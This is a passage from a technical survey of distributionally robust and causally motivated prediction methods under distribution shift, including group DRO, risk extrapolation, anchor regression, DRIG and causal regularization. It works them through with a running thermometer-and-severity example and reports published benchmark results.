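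This works only if the severity follows the exposure. If the modeler assigns a finite transport cost to the noise in the features but keeps $Y$ fixed, as in the fairness version, the penalty is $\|(b_1+b_2,\,b_2)\|$, which pulls both coefficients towards zero. If they assign the same finite cost to all three noise terms, the penalty is $\sqrt{R_P(b)}$, because each term has variance 1. The worst-case risk is then $(1+\sqrt\delta)^2R_P(b)$, and least squares is optimal at every radius.

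The next table uses the same strength as the previous one.

| What can move | What the modeler must know | Coefficients | Risk if the thermometers get noise of variance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, $Y$ fixed | Nothing about causes | (0.21, 0.36) | 0.98 |
| The thermometer only | Which features can shift without affecting $Y$ | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 |
| Noise in both features, $Y$ fixed | The equations linking the features | (0.08, 0.25) | 1.19 |
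| Noise in both features, $Y$ follows | All the equations, including the one for $Y$ | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 |
| All three noise terms | All the equations | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 |

The fourth row requires much more knowledge than the second but gives the same predictor. Someone who knows the equation for $Y$ already knows the causal predictor, and any mistake in that equation carries over to the predictor. Suppose the modeler believes that exposure raises severity by 0.5 per unit when the true effect is 1. The penalty becomes $\|(0.5-b_1-0.5b_2,\,b_2)\|$, and a large budget leads to the predictor (0.5, 0). Its risk is 1.25 without a shift and 3.75 if the exposure gets noise of variance 10, whereas least squares has risk 0.5 in both cases.

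The extra knowledge is useful when the shift can't be described by listing which features move. Suppose the thermometer reading also rises with room temperature, which is recorded and has variance 1 in training, and only room temperature will change. Least squares subtracts half the room temperature from half the reading, so changes in room temperature cancel out and the risk stays at 0.5. A cost on the noise in room temperature does not change this predictor at any budget, but feature weights do. If they let both the reading and the room temperature move, a large budget removes both from the predictor and raises the risk to 1. If they let only the room temperature move, a large budget keeps the reading but removes the correction for room temperature, so the risk grows with the shift.

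For nonlinear models, Ehyaei and colleagues give an approximation for small budgets, in which the penalty depends on how fast the loss changes as the noise and the variables it affects change. In tests on income and criminal-justice data, they first estimated linear equations. Their method made predictions more consistent between similar people but slightly less accurate. They did not test it on shifted data.

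### Requiring the noise terms to stay independent

A noise-based cost still lets the opponent make thermometer errors depend on the patient. In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) rule this out by requiring the transport plan to move each noise variable independently of the others. Every distribution in the resulting set has the same equations and independent noise terms, so only the distributions of those terms can change.

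This removes a mismatch between the ball and the intervention set in the two-feature example. If only $e_2$ can move, a budget of $\delta$ can raise its root-mean-square size from 1 to at most $1+\sqrt\delta$. The worst-case risk is therefore

$$R_P(b)+\big((1+\sqrt\delta)^2-1\big)b_2^2,$$

which is the formula for added noise with $m=(1+\sqrt\delta)^2-1$. A budget of 0.54 gives $m=2$, the predictor (0.75, 0.25) and a worst-case risk of 0.75. The ordinary ball with that budget gave (0.80, 0.20).

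Ehyaei and colleagues compare this equation-based set with two that use less causal knowledge. One uses only the order of the variables, and the other uses the causal graph, or which variables cause which. For the same budget, the equation-based set lies inside the graph-based set, which lies inside the order-based set. The graph doesn't fix the strength of an effect, so the graph-based set allows an effect that was weak in training to become strong. In a simulation with age and education, the worst-case loss was between 0.7% and 30% higher over the graph-based set than over the equation-based set. These figures are approximate because the researchers explored each set by generating 10,000 distributions.

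Knowing the equations also reduces the amount of data needed. With 20 variables and squared costs, halving the radius needed for an ordinary ball to contain the true distribution takes about a million times as much data, compared with about 16 times as much when the noise terms are independent and the equations are known. In practice the equations usually have to be estimated, but small errors in them cause only small errors in a relaxed version of the distance that penalizes dependence between the noise terms instead of forbidding it. The main obstacle is computational, because there is no general dual formula for the worst-case risk yet. The simulation also compared the sets without training a predictor on either.

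### "Causal" transport in operations research

In operations research, causal optimal transport usually refers to the order in which information arrives. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Decision-making with Side Information*, consider a manager who sees side information $X$, such as the weather, before ordering stock to meet demand $Y$. Write $X'$ for the side information after a move. A transport plan is causal in their sense if

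$$X'\perp Y\mid X,$$

so that, given the old side information, the new side information doesn't depend on the old demand. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, use the same definition and add an entropy term that excludes discrete distributions from the set.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture of a cat, treating pixel position as $X$ and color channel as $Y$. Moving the whole cat gives a Wasserstein distance of 2.30, while moving only its red channel gives 0.50, although the second picture looks artificial. The causal distance is 2.77 for moving the whole cat and 6.39 for moving only the red channel. Moving only the red channel makes the new position depend on the color, which a causal plan does not allow.

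This restriction doesn't hold the mechanism for $Y$ fixed, because it still allows the earlier shift in which every patient's severity rises slightly while the features stay the same. The order of information can also be the reverse of the causal order. For example, a doctor reads the thermometer before learning how severe the infection is, but the severity causes the reading.

The two meanings lead to different predictors even if only the thermometer can move. Under a causal plan, the opponent can use a patient's features but not the severity. With Gaussian noise, the features give no information about the error of least squares, so the opponent can do no more harm than independent noise would. The worst-case risk of least squares is therefore $0.5+\delta/4$. Any other predictor makes errors that the opponent can partly predict from the features and exploit. Least squares is optimal for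 budgets below 2, and the causal predictor is optimal for budgets above 2. Intermediate predictors, such as (0.75, 0.25), are never uniquely optimal.

The restriction can also have no effect. If no two training examples have the same features, the features determine which example is being moved, and therefore its $Y$, so every transport plan is causal in this sense. Yang and colleagues show that the method then reduces to ordinary Wasserstein DRO.

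## Building the set from training environments: mixtures and extrapolations

A modeler with data from several environments can build the ambiguity set from them instead of choosing a transport cost. The simplest such set contains all mixtures of the environments. A larger set also contains extrapolations, which extend the differences between environments beyond those seen in the data.

In the two-feature example, suppose environment A is the unshifted training distribution and environment B adds noise of variance 1 to the thermometer readings. Protecting against every mixture of A and B gives the predictor (0.67, 0.33). Extrapolating beyond these mixtures moves the predictor closer to the causal one, without anyone having to specify which feature can shift.

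### Mixtures of whole environments

Suppose there are $K$ environments, and $R_e(f)$ is the risk of $f$ in environment $e$. A mixture with weights $\lambda_e$ has risk $\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, so the worst mixture is always a single environment:

$$\max_{\lambda_e\ge0,\ \sum_e\lambda_e=1}\ \sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)=\max_e R_e(f).$$

Minimizing this quantity is called group DRO. In the example, $R_B=R_A+b_2^2$, so every predictor has at least as much risk in B as in A. Group DRO therefore minimizes the risk in B alone, which gives (0.67, 0.33). Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from A and B gives (0.6, 0.4). Group DRO offers no guarantee for thermometers noisier than those in B.

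The populations that the mixtures include depend on how the modeler groups the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made one group for each combination of the label and a misleading attribute. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Because waterbirds on land and landbirds on water each have their own group, the mixtures include a population where every bird has the wrong background. If the modeler had grouped the images by photographer, the mixtures might not have included such a population.

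Group DRO can lose its effect once a large network fits every training example, as can the reweighting schemes that Zhai and colleagues analyzed. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helped consistently only when they stopped the network from fitting the data perfectly, for example by ending training early. The table gives accuracy on the worst test group. In CelebA, the task is to predict hair color, which correlates with gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" correlate with contradiction.

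| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to three points compared with ordinary training.

### Mixtures of the conditional distribution only

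A hospital that wants to use a model often has its own patients' features but no labels for them. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use these features to shrink the set. They fix the feature distribution at the one observed in the target population and let only the distribution of $Y$ given the features be an unknown mixture of those in the source environments.

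They also replace the loss with $(Y-f(X))^2-Y^2$, which measures how much better $f$ predicts than a constant guess of zero. If $f_e$ is the best predictor in environment $e$, the robust predictor is then a weighted average of the source predictors:

$$f^*=\sum_e q_ef_e,\qquad q=\arg\min_q\ \mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_e q_ef_e(X)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where the expectation is over the target features and the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The solution is the average closest to zero. It keeps whatever the source predictors agree on and cancels effects whose sign varies between them. The modeler can fit each $f_e$ with any machine learning method and then solve a small quadratic program for the weights. Prior knowledge about the mixture can enter as any convex restriction on $q$.

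The choice of loss matters here. With plain squared error, a source with much noisier outcomes than the others receives all the weight, even though no predictor could have removed that noise. A third option is regret, the excess risk over the best predictor for each distribution. It ignores the noise as well, but solving for the weights becomes NP-hard under general convex restrictions. (An NP-hard problem has no known algorithm that is fast on every instance.)

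In the two-feature example with Gaussian noise, the source predictors are (0.5, 0.5) for A and (0.67, 0.33) for B, and the method picks B's. Suppose the target hospital's thermometers have added noise of variance 10. Their readings would have variance 13 instead of 3, so a modeler could detect the shift without any labels. But no average of the two source predictors puts less weight on the thermometer reading than (0.67, 0.33), which has risk 1.67 at the target hospital. A modeler who knew that only the thermometers had changed could calculate the shift strength from the variance and use (0.92, 0.08), which has risk 0.92.

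Other recent methods also build sets from several sources. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) splits the source into several artificial ones when only one is available. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) uses the intersection of Wasserstein balls around the sources.

### Letting weights go negative

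*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes a larger set, and calls the method REx. The weights still sum to one, but each may fall as low as $-\alpha$ for some chosen $\alpha\ge0$. Such a weighted sum is called an affine combination. Its worst case again has a simple form:

1. Give every environment the minimum weight, $-\alpha$. The weights now sum to $-K\alpha$, so a total of $1+K\alpha$ remains to be distributed.
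2. The opponent gains most by giving all of it to the environment with the largest risk.
3. The worst-case risk is therefore
$$(1+K\alpha)\max_eR_e(f)-\alpha\sum_eR_e(f).$$

This equals the largest risk plus $K\alpha$ times the gap between the largest risk and the average. At $\alpha=0$ it is group DRO. As $\alpha$ grows, the gap dominates, and the predictor must have nearly the same risk in every environment, even if that means doing worse in the easy ones.

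In the example, the worst combination gives A the weight $-\alpha$ and B the weight $1+\alpha$, so the objective is $R_A+(1+\alpha)b_2^2$. This is the risk under thermometer noise of variance $1+\alpha$:

| Smallest weight allowed | Weights on A and B | Coefficients | Matching shift strength $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | 1 |
| −1 | −1 and 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | 2 |
| −9 | −9 and 10 | (0.92, 0.08) | 10 |
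| No limit | – | (1, 0) | Unlimited |

A minimum weight of −1 thus gives the best predictor for a shift of strength 2, although no training environment has a shift of that strength. The difference between A and B showed that the thermometer was the feature at risk, so the modeler didn't have to know this beforehand, but still has to get the value of $\alpha$ from another source.

The maximum makes training unstable when the worst environment keeps changing, so the same paper recommends a smoother version:

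$$\sum_eR_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_K(f)\big).$$

Both versions force equal risks in the limit, but their strengths are on very different scales. In the example, the two risks differ by $b_2^2$, so the variance penalty is $\beta b_2^4/4$, which is very flat near $b_2=0$. Reaching (0.75, 0.25) requires $\beta=96$, and reaching (0.92, 0.08) requires $\beta\approx 5{,}500$.

### When a combination matches a real intervention

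An affine combination of probability distributions is not always a probability distribution. If half the photographs in A and a tenth of those in B show a beach, then 2B − A gives beaches a probability of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

The thermometer combination happens to be a proper distribution. With Gaussian noise, the density of any reading error under B is at least 0.71 times its density under A, so twice B minus A is positive everywhere. It describes thermometers whose errors have variance 3, which a real change of thermometers could produce. If the weight on A drops below about −2.4, the density of small errors becomes negative. The risk still has a meaning, because the squared loss of a linear predictor depends only on second moments, and these still match thermometers with added noise of variance $1+\alpha$. (Berarducci and colleagues define their set through second moments directly, and an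 actual distribution attains each worst case.)

In a task from Arjovsky and colleagues, a model sorts colored handwritten digits into low and high. Color agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% at test time. Mixtures of the training environments can only produce agreement between 80% and 90%. Extrapolating with a weight of 8 on the first environment and −7 on the second gives 6.4 − 6.3 = 0.1, the agreement at test time. The rest of the distribution matches too, because the environments differ only in the probability that color agrees with the label, and every other probability is linear in it. Weights beyond 9 and −8 would make this probability negative, so the result would not be a valid distribution.

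The results in the REx paper agree with this arithmetic. Ordinary training reached 17.1% test accuracy and group DRO 22.3%, compared with 66.1% for the minimax version of REx and 68.7% for the variance version. A perfect classifier that ignored color would reach 75%. Tuning on the test environment inflated some of these figures. On four standard benchmarks without such tuning, the variance version and ordinary training were within a point of each other.

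For other shifts, extrapolation quickly leaves the set of possible interventions. Suppose the thermometers in B are as noisy as those in A but all read one unit too high. Let the predictor include a constant term. Twice B minus A then has reading errors with mean 2 and mean square 3. No distribution has those moments, because the mean square must be at least the square of the mean, which is 4 here.

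Equalizing the risks doesn't give the causal predictor here. The predictor $0.56X_1+0.44X_2-0.22$ predicts 0.22 too low on average in A and 0.22 too high in B, so its risk is 0.56 in both. No other predictor with equal risks has a lower risk, and REx returns this predictor when $\alpha$ is unlimited. If the thermometers later read three units too high, its risk rises to 1.74, while the causal predictor's risk is still 1.

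One of the theorems in the REx paper rules out such coincidences by requiring more environments. It assumes a linear model with no hidden causes and, for each feature, three environments in which that feature is set to different constants. A predictor with equal risk across all of these environments must have the causal coefficients. Three values are needed because the risk is a quadratic function of the constant, so a wrong predictor can have the same risk at two values but not at three.

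### Unequal noise and hidden causes

Risks can also differ between environments for reasons unrelated to spurious features. In the example with noisier thermometers in B, suppose that doctors in A record severity with an independent error of variance 0.25 and doctors in B record it exactly. The risks are now $R_A+0.25$ and $R_A+b_2^2$. They are equal when $b_2=0.5$, so REx with a strong penalty returns (0.5, 0.5), which is the ordinary least squares solution in A. The recording errors hide the difference in risk that would have revealed the noisier thermometers. The REx paper acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish inherent noise from a poor fit, and reports poor results in linear simulations where the noise varies.

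Comparing gradients avoids this problem. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, observe that the gradient of the risk at the causal coefficients is the same in every environment, though not necessarily zero, even when hidden variables affect both the features and $Y$, provided the environments don't change those hidden influences. In the example, the derivative with respect to $b_2$ at (1, 0) is −2 in both A and B because the thermometer always carries the same information about $e_Y$. Independent recording errors add a constant to the risk, so they don't change its gradient.

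Their method therefore minimizes the average risk plus a penalty on the variance of the gradients. They connect it to DRO by bounding the worst risk over affine combinations. The bound is the average risk plus $1+K\alpha$ times the sum of two terms, which measure how much the gradients and the mean square of $Y$ differ between environments. The method reduces only the average risk and the gradient term, because no predictor can change the term for $Y$.

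In the example, the gradients in A and B differ by $2b_2$, so a strong penalty gives (1, 0) with or without the recording errors. If B instead had extra noise in severity, the same penalty would give (0, 1), the best predictor for unlimited noise of that kind. So affine combinations can cover interventions on the target and on hidden variables, which intervention sets usually exclude, but only if the shifts are of a kind that already occurs between the training environments. If the thermometers had been equally good in A and B, neither penalty would have protected against worse thermometers.

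Bellot and van der Schaar tested this on chest X-rays from two hospitals. The first hospital supplied 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases in the training environments, and 10% at test time. Test accuracy was 52.7% for ordinary training, 53.0% for group DRO, 57.7% for REx and 63.1% for the gradient penalty. On speech recordings of patients with Parkinson's disease, REx and the gradient penalty both reached about 72%, compared with 63% for ordinary training.

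The rescaling penalty of invariant risk minimization is, in practice, a squared derivative of each environment's risk. It has a related weakness when the training environments are too similar. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that this derivative is small whenever the training loss is small, so a large network can keep the penalty small while relying on spurious features. They propose extrapolating the penalty itself. To make it linear in the distribution, they square the derivative for each example before averaging, then apply the minimax or variance form of REx to each environment's average.

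In a linear simulation with two fairly similar training environments and a target with five causes and five effects, the minimax form cut the squared error in the causal coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22. It was less stable in large image networks, where the variance form worked better. Averaged over four image datasets, the variance form raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%, compared with 48.4% for ordinary training. Nearly all of the advantage over ordinary training comes from two datasets with artificial colors. On the other two, ordinary training scored 76.7% and 57.7%, and the variance form scored 75.9% and 58.4%.

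Squaring before averaging also penalizes the causal predictor. In the two-feature example, this predictor's original penalty is zero because the derivatives for individual examples cancel out, but its new penalty is 4. A predictor that always predicts zero has a new penalty of 0, so a strong enough penalty would shrink the causal coefficient as well.

### Is extrapolation harder than interpolation?

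In a single round, the opponent's best choice comes from a finite list whether or not negative weights are allowed. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, argue that looking at a single round therefore obscures the difference in difficulty between the two cases, and they study a repeated game. In each of $T$ rounds, the player chooses a predictor and the opponent chooses a combination of the $K$ environments. The player then incurs the resulting risk and sees the combination. The player's regret is the total risk minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight.

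An opponent who must use mixtures can force any algorithm's regret to grow at least as fast as $\log T$. Ordinary training on all the environments seen so far achieves that rate, so no method that accounts for worst cases can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

Negative weights make the game much harder. Subtracting one bowl-shaped risk from another can leave a function with many separate minima. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against an opponent who reacts to the player's choices. If the opponent must fix the whole sequence in advance, slower growth is possible, but achieving it is NP-hard. The proof encodes the problem of finding a graph's largest set of vertices with no edges between them in the difference of two bowl-shaped functions. A player whose regret grew more slowly than $T$ would approximate the solution to that problem, and even approximating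 it is NP-hard.

With unlimited computing power, the gap is modest. The best achievable regret then grows as $\sqrt T$, and ordinary training with a random term added to the loss achieves this rate. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ordinary training, or this noisy variant, is minimax optimal for both interpolation and extrapolation.

That conclusion depends on the game's assumptions. The risks in the original environments must be strongly convex, which excludes neural networks. The player learns the full risk function after every round and can retrain. Performance is averaged over a long sequence of rounds and compared with that of one fixed predictor. If every test environment is A, the group DRO predictor (0.67, 0.33) loses 0.056 per round compared with least squares, while the loss for a player who retrains quickly shrinks to almost nothing. But the regret guarantee is of little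 use to someone who cannot retrain after a bad first round. If a model trained on A is deployed once, in B, least squares has risk 0.75 and group DRO has risk 0.67.

The hardness result also concerns arbitrary strongly convex risks, and the problem can be much easier when the risks come from a causal model. In the two-feature example, the objective $R_A+(1+\alpha)b_2^2$ has a single minimum for every $\alpha$. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies the same minimax problem as REx for linear models in which environments differ by noise added to the features. It allows hidden variables but requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same variance in every environment.

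One of their examples has the same graph as the two-feature example, with the noise in both features scaled by an environment-specific variance $v$. The risk is

$$v\big[(1-b_1-b_2)^2+b_2^2\big]+(1-b_2)^2.$$

Two environments with different $v$ have equal risks only if the bracket is zero, which happens only at (1, 0). So equal risks across two environments are enough to identify the causal predictor. Two environments can be enough for any number of features, as long as the added noise varies in enough directions.

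Under such conditions, they prove that every point to which gradient descent can converge is a global optimum, and that the optimum approaches the causal coefficients as $\alpha$ grows. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of features. Earlier methods that test every subset of features for invariance took more than half an hour with 25 features, which have over 33 million subsets.

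## Amplifying the shifts seen in training: anchor regression and its successors

Risk extrapolation amplifies the differences between the environments' risks, and the result may not correspond to any real distribution. Anchor regression and its successors instead amplify the differences between environments in the data's means, or in its variances and covariances. For linear predictors with squared loss, each amount of amplification then corresponds to a set of proper distributions, and the worst-case risk over that set has a simple formula.

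In the earlier example, environment A is the unshifted distribution and environment B adds noise of variance 1 to the thermometer readings. Anchor regression on the environment label returns the pooled least squares solution (0.6, 0.4) however much it amplifies the shifts, because the means are the same in A and B. Two later methods also use changes in variance, and both can return (0.75, 0.25), the best predictor for added noise of variance 2.

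### Anchor regression

An anchor is an observed variable $Z$ that influences the system from outside and that nothing in the system influences. It can be a label, such as the hospital or the year, or a numerical variable. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume linear equations to which the anchor adds a shift $\Lambda Z$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ determines which variables it pushes and how hard. These may include $Y$ and hidden variables, which an instrument must not affect directly. With all variables centered, anchor regression minimizes

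$$\mathbb E\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_Z)(Y-b^\top X))^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[(P_Z(Y-b^\top X))^2\big].$$

Here $P_Z$ replaces a variable by its best linear prediction from the anchor, and $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves it unchanged. If the anchor is an environment label, $P_Z$ gives the average error in each environment. The first term then measures how widely the errors scatter around these averages, and the second measures how much the averages differ.

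At $\gamma=1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary risk, so the method is least squares. At $\gamma=0$ it ignores differences between the environment averages, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches two-stage least squares, provided that solution is unique. The estimate can be computed by multiplying the part of the data explained by the anchor by $\sqrt\gamma$ and then running least squares. At $\gamma=4$, for example, this doubles the distances between the environment averages.

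The main theorem states that this objective equals the worst-case risk over all shifts $v$ with

$$vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,\Lambda\,\mathbb E[ZZ^\top]\,\Lambda^\top.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that no linear combination of the variables has a larger mean square on the left than on the right. The proof takes three steps:

1. Because the equations are linear, the error of $b$ is $w^\top(\varepsilon+\Lambda Z)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $w$ depends on $b$. The anchor explains the part $w^\top\Lambda Z$. The objective is therefore $\mathbb E[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2]+\gamma\,w^\top\Lambda\,\mathbb E[ZZ^\top]\Lambda^\top w$.
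2. Under a new shift $v$ the error is $w^\top(\varepsilon+v)$, with risk $\mathbb E[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2]+(w^\top v)^2$.
3. The constraint on $v$ limits $(w^\top v)^2$ to exactly the second term of the objective, and some permitted $v$ reaches that limit.

In the earlier case, the thermometers in B are no noisier but read one unit too high. Relative to the overall average, the readings are half a unit low in A and half a unit high in B. The anchor penalty is then $\gamma b_2^2/4$ and has the same effect as added noise of variance $\gamma/4$. At $\gamma=8$ the solution is (0.75, 0.25), and the guarantee covers readings up to 1.41 units from the average in either direction.

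As $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches the causal predictor (1, 0). Risk extrapolation did not find it in this case because average errors of opposite sign can give equal risks. Anchor regression compares the average errors rather than the risks.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also show why a finite $\gamma$ can be preferable to the causal solution. In their example, a hidden variable raises both a feature and the target, the true effect of the feature is 1, and the anchor moves the feature up or down by one unit. Least squares gives a coefficient of 1.67, two-stage least squares gives 1, and anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ gives 1.29. If the feature later shifts by 1.8 units, the risk is 4.66 for least squares, 5 for two-stage least squares, and 4.28 for anchor regression. The causal coefficient has a lower risk than the anchor regression coefficient only for shifts larger than about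 3.5 units.

### Using changes in variance: DRIG

Shen and colleagues extend this idea to environments that differ in their noise as well as their averages. Their method, Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), minimizes

$$R_0(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\big(R_e(b)-R_0(b)\big),$$

where $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$ and the weights $\omega_e$ sum to one. Environment 0 is a reference whose noise has the smallest second moments in every direction, so every predictor has its lowest risk there. At $\gamma=0$ the method is least squares on the reference environment, and at $\gamma=1$ it is least squares on the pooled data.

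Let $S_e$ be the second-moment matrix of the noise terms in environment $e$. For linear equations that stay the same, Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimizes the worst-case risk over all test noise $v$ with

$$\mathbb E[vv^\top]\preceq S_0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S_e-S_0).$$

In the two-feature example with noisier thermometers in B and equal weights, the objective is $R_A+\gamma b_2^2/2$. This is the risk under added noise of variance $\gamma/2$, so $\gamma=4$ gives (0.75, 0.25) and $\gamma=2$ gives the group DRO solution (0.67, 0.33).

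With two environments, this objective is an affine combination of the two risks, as in risk extrapolation. At $\gamma=4$, it gives A the weight −1 and B the weight 2. With more environments the methods differ, because risk extrapolation puts all the extra weight on the worst environment, while DRIG distributes it according to $\omega_e$.

DRIG also handles the thermometers that read one unit too high. It measures shifts from the average in A, so the offset adds $b_2^2$ to the risk in B, just as noise of variance 1 would. The resulting set limits only the mean square of the reading error, and therefore includes constant offsets, random noise and mixtures of the two. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective when only averages move and both measure them from the reference environment. (Anchor regression needed $\gamma=8$ above because it measured shifts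 from the overall average.)

One of their examples has both kinds of shift. A feature $X$ raises $Y$ by 2 per unit, and the noise terms in $X$ and $Y$ each have variance 1, with covariance 0.5. In the second environment, $X$ gets an extra shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The table below compares coefficients calculated from this description. The last column gives the mean square of a future shift in $X$ at which the causal coefficient becomes as good as the one in that row.

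| Method | Coefficient | Risk without a shift | Causal coefficient draws level at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference environment | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Least squares, pooled | 2.31 | 0.79 | 2.25 |
| Group DRO | 2.22 | 0.83 | 3.50 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 2.24 | 0.82 | 3.25 |
| DRIG, $\gamma=5$ | 2.12 | 0.89 | 7.25 |
| Causal | 2.00 | 1.00 | – |

Anchor regression amplifies only the shift's mean of 0.5, which accounts for a fifth of the shift's mean square. At the same $\gamma$, DRIG amplifies the whole shift, so it protects against much stronger shifts but has a higher risk when there is none.

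The difference between anchor regression and DRIG grows with the number of features. Two environments differ in their averages by a single vector, however many features there are, so anchor regression can add protection beyond pooled least squares in only one direction. DRIG can protect in all directions if the noise in every variable differs between the environments.

### Causal regularization

DRIG needs a reference environment and fixed linear equations. Berarducci and colleagues drop both requirements and need only two environments with finite second moments. Let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be the second-moment matrices of $(X,Y)$ in the two environments. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution whose second-moment matrix $M$ satisfies

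$$M\preceq\tfrac12(M_A+M_B)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}M_\Delta^+,$$

where $M_\Delta^+$ is a version of the difference between the two matrices that has no negative directions. They build it from the features. Let $G_\Delta$ be the difference between the feature blocks of the two matrices, and $c_\Delta$ the difference in the products $\mathbb E[XY]$. The difference between the two risks is flat at any $b^*$ that solves $G_\Delta b^*=c_\Delta$. Replacing each eigenvalue of $G_\Delta$ by its absolute value gives a matrix $G_\Delta^+$, and the worst-case risk over the set is

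$$\tfrac12\big(R_A(b)+R_B(b)\big)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(b-b^*)^\top G_\Delta^+(b-b^*).$$

This holds because a prediction error is a linear combination of $X$ and $Y$, so its mean square cannot exceed the value given by the bounding matrix. A Gaussian distribution with exactly that second-moment matrix attains the bound. The minimizer has a closed form because the objective is quadratic in $b$.

In the two-feature example, A and B differ only in the variance of the readings, so the penalty is $\gamma b_2^2/2$. Adding the average risk gives $R_A+(1+\gamma)b_2^2/2$, which is minimized at (0.75, 0.25) when $\gamma=3$.

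| Method | Noise variance it protects against | $\gamma$ that gives (0.75, 0.25) | Limit for large $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression on the label | 1/2 | None | (0.6, 0.4) |
| DRIG, equal weights | $\gamma/2$ | 4 | (1, 0) |
| Causal regularization | $(1+\gamma)/2$ | 3 | (1, 0) |

The absolute values matter when neither environment is less variable than the other in every direction. Suppose a third environment, C, has good thermometers but extra variance of 1 in the exposure. The risk in C minus the risk in B is $(1-b_1-b_2)^2-b_2^2$, which has a saddle point at (1, 0). It rises in some directions from there and falls in others, so DRIG has no valid reference environment. Causal regularization turns the falling directions into rising ones, so its penalty is smallest at (1, 0), and large values of $\gamma$ again lead to the causal predictor.

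### What causality adds to the guarantee

None of these steps involves causation. The set can even contain distributions that no intervention on the thermometers or the exposure could produce. In the two-feature example with $\gamma=3$, it includes a population in which exposure and severity are unrelated, each with variance 0.3, and every thermometer reads zero. Berarducci and colleagues also apply the method to two environments with different causal graphs, where $Y$ causes $X_2$ in one and $X_2$ causes $Y$ in the other, and the bound on worst-case risk still holds.

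Earlier work suggested that these guarantees do not depend on causal structure. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show, without using structural equations, that for Gaussian data anchor regression minimizes a quantile of the risk across values of the anchor. At $\gamma=3.84$, for instance, it minimizes the 95th percentile. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) likewise suggests using such procedures for robustness, whether or not anyone interprets the coefficients causally.

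The most robust predictor need not be causal either. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, give a medical example in which socioeconomic status affects a patient's current health with strength $\beta_X$ and the long-term outcome with strength $\beta_Y$, and current health affects the outcome with strength $\alpha$. If we predict the outcome from current health alone, the coefficient that is robust to arbitrary changes in socioeconomic status is $\alpha+\beta_Y/\beta_X$. The causal coefficient $\alpha$ is best when socioeconomic status doesn't vary.

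Berarducci and colleagues find the same thing in a system with a hidden variable, where the second environment shifts $Y$ and both features. The causal coefficients are (1, 0), but the path leads to about (0.44, −0.92) because shifts in $Y$ change its effect but not its cause.

For the limit of causal regularization to be causal, they require three further conditions:

- The average of $Y$ given its direct causes is the same linear function in every environment.
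- The error of the causal predictor has the same average product with each feature in every environment.
- The environments differ enough to make $G_\Delta$ invertible.

The second condition amounts to the equal gradients that Bellot and van der Schaar rely on. The third fails for A and B because only the thermometers changed. Every predictor with $b_2=0$ then has zero penalty, and the method picks the one that fits the pooled data best, (1, 0). If a second thermometer had been equally good in both environments, the limiting predictor would have used it.

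Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG's limit equals the causal predictor under similar conditions, namely that the shifts vary the features in every direction and do not act directly on $Y$ or the hidden variables. Their robustness guarantee holds without these conditions.

The robustness guarantee comes from the bound on second moments, and the causal predictor is the solution only for certain bounds, so a predictor is not robust simply because it is causal. But a causal model can justify expecting the next environment to respect a bound computed from the last two, which the mathematics alone cannot. If the equations stay fixed and future shifts act on the same variables as past ones, the new distribution falls inside the set for a large enough $\gamma$.

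If a vaccine instead cancels the effect of exposure on severity, the equation for $Y$ changes, and the resulting distribution lies outside the set at every $\gamma$. The risk of (0.75, 0.25) rises to 1.19, above its supposed worst case of 0.75, and the causal predictor has a risk of 2. Someone who knows that a vaccination campaign is coming can foresee this, but it can't be inferred from the second moments of A and B.

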